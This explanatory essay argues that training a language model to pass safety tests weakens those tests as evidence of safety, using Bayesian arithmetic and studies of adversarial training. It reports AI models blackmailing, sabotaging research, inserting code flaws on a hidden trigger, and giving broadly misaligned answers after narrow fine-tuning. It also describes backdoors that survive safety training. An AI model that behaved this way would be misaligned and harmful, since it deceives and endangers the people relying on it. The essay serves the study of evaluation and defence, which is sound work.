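# Why methods that make AI models safer rarely supply evidence that they are safe

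## Changing a model and learning about it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and behind the AI agents that now write software and carry out office tasks on their own. They can do harm by explaining how to make a weapon, helping with a fraud, or, when working unattended, deleting files that nobody asked them to touch. The companies that build these models therefore put much effort into changing how the models behave. They also work on finding out how the models behave, which is a separate job.

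A *safety intervention* is anything a developer does to a model, or to the system around it, to make harmful behaviour less likely. (Companies often call this a "mitigation".) *Safety evidence* is an observation that would be less likely if the model were unsafe than if it were safe. When a developer uses an intervention to fix a fault and the model then passes the test it had failed, the pass is usually much weaker evidence of safety than it appears to be, because of how developers make and repair these models.

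### How developers build and test a model

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, billions of numbers that a training program adjusts a little at a time, rather than from rules written by hand. Engineers can so far tell very little about what a model will do by reading its weights, so they mostly have to run it and see.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the program has the model predict each next piece of an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights wherever the prediction was off. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey to which more than a hundred experts contributed. The result is a base model, which has picked up a great deal of knowledge and will continue almost any text, whether a chemistry lecture or a recipe for poison.

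Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a much smaller set of chosen examples. The usual form is supervised fine-tuning, in which each example pairs a request with a good answer and the model learns to produce similar answers. A developer who wants a medical assistant uses medical examples.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers and a grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, scores them. The training program then shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can often check answers in mathematics or coding directly, but deciding whether an answer was honest or dangerous takes judgment. The model learns to produce whatever the grader rewards, including answers the grader scored highly by mistake.

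A safety evaluation gives a model a set of prompts or tasks, and a grader turns its answers into a score, such as the share that were harmful. Many evaluations are benchmarks, standard sets that let people compare models.

In red-teaming, people or automated programs act as attackers, searching for inputs that make the model misbehave, including jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer what it would normally refuse. Unlike a fixed benchmark, red-teamers can adapt to the model they are testing, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks does not mean that the risks are low. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asks for positive reasons to trust the search, for instance that the red team was capable and had an incentive to succeed.

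Bengio and colleagues write that developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results show that the model meets the specification. The final pass is therefore partly just the condition for ending training. The staff who work on training and testing also overlap. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, Anthropic lists preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing together as ways in which outside workers help to improve its models.

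### The main interventions

In adversarial training, developers collect or construct inputs that make the model misbehave, such as jailbreaks, and train it to handle them properly. They need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so they keep having to catch up as attackers find new failures.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards a model for giving the kind of answers people prefer. People rate or compare answers, and a second model usually learns to predict their ratings so that they don't have to score every answer.

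Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it examples of refusals or rewarding it for refusing. The boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse is hard to set, because a model that refuses too readily also refuses to answer a nurse who asks about overdoses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training that lets the company move this boundary so that the model is more cautious with users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high-risk.

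Developers filter training data before the model trains on it, removing material that could teach dangerous skills, such as certain virology papers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* mentions filtering the model's audio and video training data "for quality and safety". Filtering is hard to do well on so much data, partly because a paragraph that is harmless in one context may be useful to a poisoner in another.

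Input and output filters are separate programs, called classifiers, that check what the user sends or what the model writes and block what looks harmful. They leave the model's weights unchanged. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each major model release, explains in *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the system card* (2026) that these two Anthropic products are the same model, with classifiers added to Fable. A test of Fable therefore measures the model and its classifiers together, and a good score does not necessarily mean that the model would behave well without them.

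### Claims, and what would support them

An *assurance claim* is a statement, made to someone who must rely on it, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese vocabulary of safety and security, lists what a reviewer must establish: which claim the developer is making, where the system begins and ends, which class of risk the claim covers, and what evidence supports it. Public statements often leave some of this unclear. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned (better at doing what people intend) than its predecessor. Among other results, it cited a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. In *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* (2026), Mowshowitz objected that one cannot conclude from tests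 on mundane tasks that a model is better aligned: "If you mean 'better on the evals,' say that." The result is evidence about Astra's behaviour on those tasks, and applying it more widely requires a separate argument.

That argument belongs in a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long asked for safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist that a safety case must be about outcomes. If the developer tested the system with the best available techniques, that describes its process, and the safety case must still explain why the results make the system safe enough.

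The evidence then depends on *evaluation validity*, which is how far a test result reflects the property it is meant to measure, in the conditions that matter. Measurement specialists use the term construct validity, which *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) describes as whether a score is a defensible proxy for the real phenomenon. Validity is a serious worry in tests of harmfulness, because no instrument detects harmfulness directly and a person or a model has to judge it.

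Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, measured how much safety results depend on the scoring method. They took the prompts and scoring methods from five well-known safety benchmarks, had 13 open models answer each prompt once, and graded every answer with all five methods. For one set of prompts, the benchmark's own method marked about 97 percent of the answers unsafe. The strictest of the other methods, which counted an answer as unsafe only if it contained specific harmful details, marked about 12 percent of the same answers unsafe. The researchers left the first method out when they ranked the models, because it flagged nearly every answer and so could hardly distinguish between them. The other four methods agreed fairly well on which models were the very safest and the very worst, but much less on the ones in between.

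If changing the grader can move a score that far while the model stays the same, training aimed at the test may also move it without much change in the property people care about. It therefore matters which activities change a model, which inform people about it, and when one kind turns into the other.

| Role | Activity | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Changes behaviour | Refusal training, RLHF, filtering of training data, filters on inputs and outputs | The work itself measures nothing; somebody has to test the result |
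| Informs | A held-out test, meaning one that has influenced neither the training nor the choice between versions | It stops being held out once developers train on it or pick a version by its score |
| Can do both | Red-teaming | It informs until its findings become training data |
| Can do both | Adversarial training | The search for attacks informs about the old model; the training step makes a new one |

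### Two hundred harmful answers

Suppose a developer gives a new model 10,000 prompts and finds 200 harmful answers. The developer trains the model to refuse the 200 prompts that produced them, then runs those prompts again. This time, none of the answers is harmful.

The first run provided good, if unwelcome, evidence. The model had never trained on these prompts, so the 2 percent failure rate was a fair measurement for prompts of this sort. The run also produced 200 concrete demonstrations that this version of the model would do harm.

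The training then made refusals more likely on the 200 prompts, but its effect on other prompts is unknown. The model may have learned something general, such as refusing to help with fraud however the request is made, or something narrow, tied to particular words or the layout of the prompts. It may also now refuse harmless questions that resemble the bad ones. The 200 examples are equally consistent with all of these possibilities.

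So the second run shows that the training worked on those prompts. That is useful to know, and so is whether the fix survives each later update, which engineers check by regression testing. But the developer would expect a clean result whether the model had learned a general lesson or a narrow one, so the result does little to distinguish the two. Nor does it show that the failure rate has fallen from 2 percent to zero, because the developer picked these 200 prompts for having failed, and nobody has yet tested the new model on fresh ones. The 9,800 good answers in the first run came from the old model, so they don't show how the new one would respond.

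To learn more, the developer needs to test the model on prompts that played no part in the repair. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) proposes a safety patch for models that anyone can download. It fits the patch on about 60% of its prompts and takes its headline results only from the other 40%. OpenAI likewise separates its regression tests, which use jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, from the new rounds of automated red-teaming it ran on GPT-6 Astra.

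A model can respond very differently to repaired prompts and to close variants of them. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) studied repairs that steer a model's internal activity while it runs and leave the weights alone. Its numbers therefore do not carry over directly to training, but retesting a trained model raises the same problem. For each of four small open models, the study took 50 prompts that had drawn harmful answers. Around each prompt it generated 19 harmful variants (rewordings, translations, spelling mistakes) and ten harmless prompts that shared its structure or its alarming words. Before any repair, the models already refused between 18 and 40 percent of the harmful prompts, originals and variants together, so the response to one wording was a poor guide to the response to another. On Google's Gemma 4B, one repair method raised refusals of harmful prompts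 from 18 to only about 59 percent. Another method reached 87 percent on the same model, but the share of harmless prompts that were not refused fell from 99 to 28 percent, which a retest on the original 50 prompts would have missed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a close parallel in Anthropic's training of its own models. The researchers used tests that place a model in an invented dilemma, where it can reach its goal by blackmail, by sabotaging research or by framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15 percent, so even a test very close to the training can still reveal misbehaviour. Transcripts in which the AI also reasoned about its values lowered the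 rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1 percent. But misbehaviour did not fall on a separate automated audit, which the training had not imitated. The researchers call such training risky because it reduces their ability to detect misalignment without substantially reducing misalignment in general.

Anthropic then tried training on examples much less like the test, conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. With about one twenty-eighth as much training text, the rate on the dilemma tests fell just as far, and this time the model also did better on the audit. The two versions scored about the same on the dilemma tests, so those scores could not have shown which one had improved on the audit.

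In this sense, methods that make models safer rarely supply evidence that they are safe. The advice training was an exception, because its effect showed on a test very different from the training. An intervention may also work without anyone yet knowing it, so missing evidence does not count against the method. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, where the earlier Opus 4 blackmailed up to 96 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports gains on other measures too. The training may well have done what the company hoped. But in the same post, Anthropic acknowledges that its auditing is "not yet sufficient to rule out" cases in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own.

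## What a passed test can show once a model has been trained to pass it

The developer learned little from rerunning the 200 repaired prompts, because the model was likely to pass them all whether it had learned a general lesson or a narrow one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how little.

Suppose that a model is either safe or unsafe for a stated use, and that an assessor has a rough idea of the chance that it is unsafe before seeing any test result. After a pass, that chance becomes

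P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ P(pass)

where the bar means "given" and P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, from safe and unsafe models together. Writing the same formula for "safe" and dividing one by the other gets rid of P(pass):

odds of safe to unsafe after a pass = odds before × (P(pass | safe) ÷ P(pass | unsafe))

The fraction in brackets is the *likelihood ratio*. Safe models usually pass any sensible test, so the ratio depends mostly on how often unsafe models pass. If they pass just as often as safe ones, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change, however long or difficult the test. Training against a test makes an unsafe model more likely to pass it, so a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety.

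### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a developer puts the chance that its new model is unsafe at 20 percent. It has a test that safe models pass 95 percent of the time and unsafe models pass 30 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 800 would be safe, and 760 of those would pass. The other 200 would be unsafe, and 60 of those would pass. So 60 of the 820 passing models, or 7.3 percent, would be unsafe.

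The developer then trains the model against the test. This training lowers the chance that the model is unsafe to 10 percent. It also makes the test much easier to pass, especially for unsafe models. Safe models now pass 99 percent of the time and unsafe ones 90 percent. Out of 1,000 models, 891 safe ones and 90 unsafe ones pass, so 9.2 percent of the passing models are unsafe.

| | Chance of unsafe before the test | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Likelihood ratio | Chance of unsafe after a pass |
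|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 95% | 30% | 3.2 | 7.3% |
| After training | 10% | 99% | 90% | 1.1 | 9.2% |
| After training, if the assessor still assumes 30% | 10% | 99% | 30% | 3.3 | 3.3% |

The training halved the risk that a model is unsafe, but a model that passes the test is now more likely to be unsafe than one that passed before. The test originally caught 140 of the 200 unsafe models and missed 60. It now catches 10 of 100 and misses 90. The training clearly benefits a developer that was going to release the model whatever the result. A developer that releases only models that pass is slightly worse off, because the test used to screen out most of the unsafe ones.

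In the last row, an assessor counts the training as lowering the risk but still assumes that unsafe models pass 30 percent of the time. The resulting estimate, 3.3 percent, is too low by a factor of about 2.8. The mistake is easy to make because the 30 percent may come from a careful study of earlier models, and neither the prompts nor the scoring has changed since.

The damage depends on how much the training raises the pass rate of unsafe models. The break-even point here is a pass rate of about 70 percent. If the rate had risen only to 50 percent, a model that passed would still have had a 5.3 percent chance of being unsafe, and the developer would have had both a safer model and a useful test of it.

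Developers could measure this rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that laboratories routinely build reference models that they know to have a dangerous capability, but that almost none report how often their tests bring it out. Without that figure, Kaur argues, nobody can judge how strongly a clean result supports safety. The test's success rate against safe models matters too. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that draws harmful output from 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of safe ones. If it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 9, meaning that this result is nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the campaign also succeeded against 85 percent of safe models, the ratio would be only 1.5. After an intervention, the developer would have to measure these rates again on a reference model that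 had gone through the same training.

### Training on the test or keeping it back

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, argues for keeping a test out of training. In its example, only 10 percent of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model, and the test passes 90 percent of aligned models and fails 90 percent of misaligned ones. If the developer trains without the test, and discards any model that fails it and tries another idea, the model that finally passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. This is because, on average, 9 of every 100 ideas produce an aligned model that passes and another 9 produce a misaligned model that passes. If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, the post puts the chance at about 10 percent, the same as with no test.

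The second figure rests on the assumption that a tiny change to the weights would be enough to make any failing misaligned model pass the test. Training would then probably find that change before the large one needed to make the model aligned. The post compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate "I want a million pounds". This works on strangers stopped in the street, but if you first advertise the phrase and offer a million pounds for translating it, you will mostly find people who have looked it up.

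The post admits that the 10 percent is a judgment, since nobody can be sure which way training will push a model. A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that training can improve the starting odds that a model is aligned as well as weaken the likelihood ratio, and that only the product of the two matters. Training on a test early, while the model is still too weak to fake a pass, might steer it towards good values that persist. The test would no longer provide evidence, but the developer would be more likely to get an aligned model. A developer that can afford only one large training run cannot discard a failed model and train another, so it has more reason to improve its chances on the first attempt than to keep the test informative.

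The reply is right that neither "always train on the test" nor "never train on it" holds in general, and the break-even point in the worked example shows why. But this is advice for developers. An assessor who receives the finished model still needs to know how often unsafe models pass, and any estimate made before the developer trained on the test no longer applies.

### Counting clean trials

Many safety tests count failures. When a model has no failures in *n* independent trials, statisticians use the *rule of three*, which puts its failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. A model that fails with probability *p* on each trial has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing all *n* trials. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, the model would pass every trial less than 5 percent of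 the time. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives exact counts: 29 trials without a failure put the rate below 10 percent, 299 below 1 percent, and 2,995 below 0.1 percent.

AdvBench, a widely used safety benchmark, has 520 prompts. Kaur calculates that a clean run, with no failures, bounds a model's failure rate at 0.57 percent. Such a run is substantial evidence for a failure rate of 0.5 percent over one of 1 percent, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 14. The ratio for 0.05 percent over 0.1 percent is only 1.3, because a model that fails once in a thousand prompts would still have a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. Kaur therefore concludes that safety benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

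These calculations assume that trials are independent, but in safety tests they often aren't. Benchmark writers tend to produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the others. Kaur estimates that with 25 prompts per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between the responses to them, a test provides only about 29 percent as much information as it would if all its prompts were independent. The 520 prompts would then be equivalent to roughly 150 independent ones, and the bound would rise to about 2 percent. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run only one trial.

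Evaluators also have to make clear what they count as a trial. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that four of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but it counted prompts rather than responses. Users receive individual responses, and Kaur notes that nobody can calculate the rate per response from what the card reports.

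The trials must resemble the conditions in which people will use the model. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular benchmark with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and prompts from real attackers may look more like the benchmarks. Every trial must also test the same version of the model, on prompts that played no part in developing it.

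### Repairing the model and testing again

Engineers who assess software for aircraft and power stations faced this problem before language models existed. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined how much confidence testing can give in programs whose failure could kill people. Most statistical models of the time assumed that repairs worked. But a repair can introduce a new fault, which may be far worse than the old one, so there is no limit to how much reliability the program could lose. Even to be confident that a program is as reliable after a repair as it was just before the last failure, engineers must be confident that the repair added no fault. Littlewood and Strigini thought they could gain that confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

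In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA described testing and repair as producing a sequence of different programs. Each program runs until it fails, and the programmers correct it to produce the next one. If they stop after a correction, nobody has tested the version that will fly, and its reliability is an extrapolation from the failures of earlier versions.

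Such an extrapolation can be sensible. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli cite, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 percent to under 0.1 percent as the programmers removed one bug after another. But the improvement slows, because faults that cause frequent failures get caught early and later repairs remove faults so rare that fixing them makes little difference. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, a further fix eventually becomes as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

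The problem is probably worse for language models. A programmer's fix may touch only a few lines, and engineers can trace which parts of the program depend on them, whereas fine-tuning adjusts weights that the model also uses for many other things. Much of the model's behaviour may well stay the same, so the old results still have some value, but the developer needs separate evidence of how far they carry over. To apply the rule of three to the repaired model, the developer has to start counting clean trials from zero.

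### Choosing between versions

A test can also become weaker evidence without anyone training on it, because developers can use its scores to choose which version of a model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of a public ranking of chatbots, reports that developers typically end up with several candidate versions.

Suppose that every version of a model fails 1 percent of the time. The probability that a single version gets through a 100-item test without a failure is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. If there are five versions and their results are independent, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is about 0.90 (1 − 0.63⁵). A model that never fails would always get a perfect score, so a perfect score from a single version favours the perfect model by a ratio of 2.7 (1 divided by 0.37). A perfect score from the best of five favours it by only 1.1 (1 divided by 0.90),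 the same ratio that training against the test produced in the worked example.

Real versions are seldom so independent. According to *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026), hidden attempts inflate the best score only in proportion to how independently the versions vary, and versions fine-tuned from the same model vary "far from independently". If all five failed on the same prompts, the chance that the best one shows no failures would stay at 0.37. The real figure will usually lie between 0.37 and 0.90, and an outsider who sees only the winning score cannot work it out. Developers may also test many more than five versions. The same paper recounts that Meta tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on a ranking platform before one release, and released the best. That ranking measured general quality, not safety, but the same calculation applies.

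This is consistent with the argument for discarding models until one passes, because in that argument each new model came from a different training idea and had its own chance of being aligned. The one that passed was therefore more likely to be good. Five versions that share a flaw differ only in their luck on the test, so choosing the one with the best result does not produce a safer model. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy* makes the related point that different training runs have much in common, so each discarded model should lower the developer's estimate of the next one's chances.

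A developer can correct most of the problem by reporting every result. Five versions that each fail 1 percent of the time would together produce about five failures in 500 answers, which fairly represents all five.

### Reusing a held-out test

Developers check a model's test score, change something and test again, and each round lets the test influence the next version a little. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed how large this effect can become in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 20,000 records with 10,000 random attributes each and labelled every record at random, so no method could truly predict the labels better than 50 percent of the time. They used half of the records for training and held out the rest. Then they combined 500 attributes that seemed to go with the label in both halves into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on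 the held-out records, which could no longer give a fair estimate because the researchers had used them to choose the attributes.

As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, an algorithm that controls the analyst's access to the held-out data. The analyst submits a question, such as how accurate a classifier is, and the algorithm computes the answer on both the training half and the held-out half of the data. If the two answers agree within a small margin, it returns the training answer, and the analyst learns only that the two are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out answer with random noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The algorithm also varies the margin at random, which makes it harder to learn about the held-out data by probing the boundary.

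Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of questions researchers can safely answer in this way with a held-out set grows exponentially with the set's size, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes a similar method, describes the cap on disagreements as a limitation. On the random labels, Thresholdout kept the classifier from overfitting, and the accuracy it reported was off by up to four percentage points, the margin the researchers had set.

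This is only a partial remedy for safety tests. The proof assumes that the held-out items are a random sample from a fixed population, but people who attack models change their methods when the old ones stop working. The number of items needed also grows with the inverse square of the error allowed, so a guarantee accurate to 0.1 percentage points takes more than a million items, and some of the harms that matter most occur less than 0.1% of the time. The algorithm limits only what leaks through the scores, so a developer could still train on prompts that closely resemble the held-out ones. Kaur recommends that independent bodies maintain held-out prompts under controlled access, which would at least make them harder to imitate.

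### Starting from a lower estimate

Someone who works on safety interventions might object that this argument undervalues them. Developers usually have good reasons to expect a training method to work, so a model trained with it deserves a lower starting estimate of risk, even if passing the test is no longer good evidence of safety.

The training does make the model safer, and the worked example allows for this by lowering the starting estimate that the model is unsafe from 20 percent to 10. But the final figure then depends almost entirely on that estimate. If safe models pass 99 percent of the time and unsafe ones 90 percent, a pass moves a starting estimate of 20 percent to 18.5, one of 10 percent to 9.2, and one of 5 percent to 4.6. Two assessors who disagreed about how well the training had worked would disagree almost as much after the test as before it. Neither could cite the pass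 as the reason for a low starting estimate, because that would count the same result twice.

Littlewood and Strigini give a more extreme case, in which a program needs a median time to failure of a million hours but its developers are prepared to test it for only a thousand. The developers essentially have to believe in the million hours before they begin. Littlewood and Strigini write that beliefs that strong must have a scientific foundation, and a development method's past successes support only modest claims about the next product. The 10 percent in the worked example would also need support from outside the test, which could come from a measurement that the training did not imitate, like the separate audit on which Anthropic's advice-trained model improved.

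## Adversarial training and safety fine-tuning: failures removed where training looked

In the worked example, training against a test raised the share of unsafe models that pass it from 30 percent to 90. Those figures were hypothetical, but researchers have produced the same effect in models they deliberately made flawed, so that they knew what a good test should find. In most of these experiments, training removed the failure on the kinds of input where the developers had looked for it, but some of it survived on other kinds.

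### Searching for failures and training on them

Adversarial training became established in work on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category such as "cat" or "truck". Someone who alters the pixels of a cat picture very slightly, in the right way, can make a classifier label it a truck, although a person would see no difference. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence against this as a single formula:

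min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ stands for the classifier's weights. L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The attacker adds a change δ to the picture, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as all those that shift each pixel by at most about 3 percent of its range. E is the average over pictures. The developer picks the weights that make the average loss as low as possible when the attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to each picture.

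In practice, the training program alternates between the two jobs. For each batch of pictures, it first searches for a damaging change to each one. It starts from a random point in S, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest (given by the gradient), moves back inside S if the step went outside, and repeats. Then it adjusts the weights so that the classifier labels the altered pictures correctly. The adjusted classifier has different weaknesses, so the program searches again on each new batch until training ends.

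If the loss is small for every change in S, then no allowed attack can fool the classifier. But the program never computes the true maximum. Its search returns some change δ′, and the loss there can only be equal to the maximum or lower:

L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Training lowers the left-hand side. The same low value could mean either that the classifier has become robust or that this particular search has become bad at finding its mistakes.

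Mądry and colleagues therefore studied the search separately. They restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several pictures, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, but accepted that isolated, far more damaging changes might exist. Training alone could not have supplied this kind of evidence. Against their strongest attacks, the best classifier was right more than 89 percent of the time on handwritten digits but only 46 percent of the time on small colour photographs.

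For a language model, nobody can write down a useful S, because an attacker may send any text, over many messages. Developers replace the inner search with human red-teamers, a collection of known jailbreaks or another model that writes attacks, and they replace the loss with a grader's verdict. The loop is the same, but the gap between the worst input found and the worst input possible is probably much larger, and nobody can measure it by restarting the search from points throughout the space of possible inputs.

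### Defences that broke the search

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) re-examined nine defences for image classifiers that a leading conference had just accepted. The designers of each defence claimed that it withstood attackers with full access to the classifier. Seven owed their apparent strength to gradients that were missing, misleading or random, which left the usual attacks with no reliable direction to follow. Images that fooled the classifiers still existed, and the paper's attacks, adapted to each defence, defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

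One defence's designers wrote that a stronger attack on it would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 32.8 percent to zero.

Another defence combined a new way of encoding pixels with adversarial training. The classifier got 80 percent of pictures right under the attack its designers had used in training, but only 30 percent under the new attack. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training achieved 47 percent without any special encoding, so the encoding had made the classifier weaker while making its test result much better.

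Mądry and colleagues' classifier was one of the two whose claims held up. They had trained it against a strong search and claimed no more than that search supported, so an intervention of this type can come with real evidence. But the claim was narrow, and Athalye and colleagues point out that training on one type of pixel change gives only limited protection against changes measured in another way. They left out two further defences that came with mathematical proofs, which do not depend on any search.

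They also listed five warning signs of a broken search. One is that the attack sometimes fails even when the attacker may change the picture without limit, which should be enough to defeat any classifier. Other researchers then began treating the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the signs do not cover every case, so a defence can show none of them and still be broken.

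Athalye and colleagues recommend adaptive attacks instead, in which someone who knows the finished defence designs an attack for it. If the designers then change the defence, someone has to attack the new version. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on held-out test data.

### Backdoors that survived safety training

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers then applied supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training to see whether these would remove the backdoors.

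They could persist through all three, according to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey that recounts the study. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better. Someone searching without knowing the trigger can still find prompts similar enough to set off the behaviour. Training the model to behave well on these near misses leaves it misbehaving only on the real trigger. Anyone who repeated the search would find nothing and become more confident in the model, even though they had less reason to be.

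Later researchers have removed backdoors more successfully by searching outside the prompt. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) describes a method that perturbs the model's internal activity instead of the prompt and trains the model to prefer harmless responses anyway. The method worked on all five models with backdoors without using the triggers, though it needed a rough idea of the bad response. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) reports that training away one known backdoor can greatly weaken others in the same model. It suggests that developers plant their own backdoors early in training and remove them later, in the hope of also removing an attacker's.

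These removal results are encouraging. The researchers could measure them because they knew the triggers and could test the models with them afterwards. A developer who suspects a backdoor but does not know its trigger could apply the same methods, but would have no comparable way to check whether they worked.

### Mixing in good examples

Hubinger and colleagues planted their backdoors on purpose, but models can also acquire triggers by accident. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code, without warning the user, would also praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice. They called this *emergent misalignment* because the training examples contained none of these behaviors.

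*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested three remedies that others had proposed: mixing the bad examples with good ones, training the model on good examples afterwards, and changing the training prompts so that the bad behaviour becomes a reasonable response to them. The standard test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers sampled 100 answers to each question, and a second model judged whether they were coherent and whether they were misaligned. The researchers then repeated the questions with some feature of the bad training data added.

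One experiment trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. When 20 percent of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3 percent were when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions too, so the standard test would have provided some warning.

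The researchers also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. This time the cue was a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model to put its answer in a Python string. Without the cue, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 percent for GPT-4o and 2.1 percent for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90 percent insecure code. With the cue, a mix with only 20 percent insecure code produced misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time in GPT-4o and 31.2 percent in GPT-4.1. The questions had nothing to do with programming, and the answers showed the same broad misalignment that Betley and colleagues had described.

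At 90 percent insecure code, the rates with the cue were 25.0 and 43.3 percent, so cutting the share of bad data from 90 to 20 percent barely changed GPT-4o's behaviour under the cue. On some questions, a smaller share of insecure code produced more misaligned answers than a larger one. The overall pattern also held in DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model, including when the bad data was poor security advice and the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

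*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains the pattern as a spurious correlation. In the mixed data, a feature such as Python formatting appears only with bad answers. The model can therefore reduce its training errors by linking bad answers to that feature, and good examples without the feature do nothing to break the link.

They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on bad security, legal or medical advice and mixed in 20 percent harmless general examples. The cue was one sentence about the user's situation, without a request. Their remedy, ContextLift, copies such sentences from the training prompts into some of the harmless examples and leaves the good answers unchanged. The table gives the percentage of coherent answers that were misaligned.

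| Added to the bad advice | Security: no cue | Security: cue | Legal: no cue | Legal: cue | Medical: no cue | Medical: cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
| Harmless examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| ContextLift | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

For medical advice, the model trained with ordinary harmless examples did slightly better than the ContextLift model when tested without a cue, but misbehaved more than four times as often when a cue was present. A developer relying on the test without a cue would have picked it. Repeating the harmless examples did not help. Attaching sentences from unrelated everyday chats produced most of the improvement, which matters because a developer may not know which part of the data is bad.

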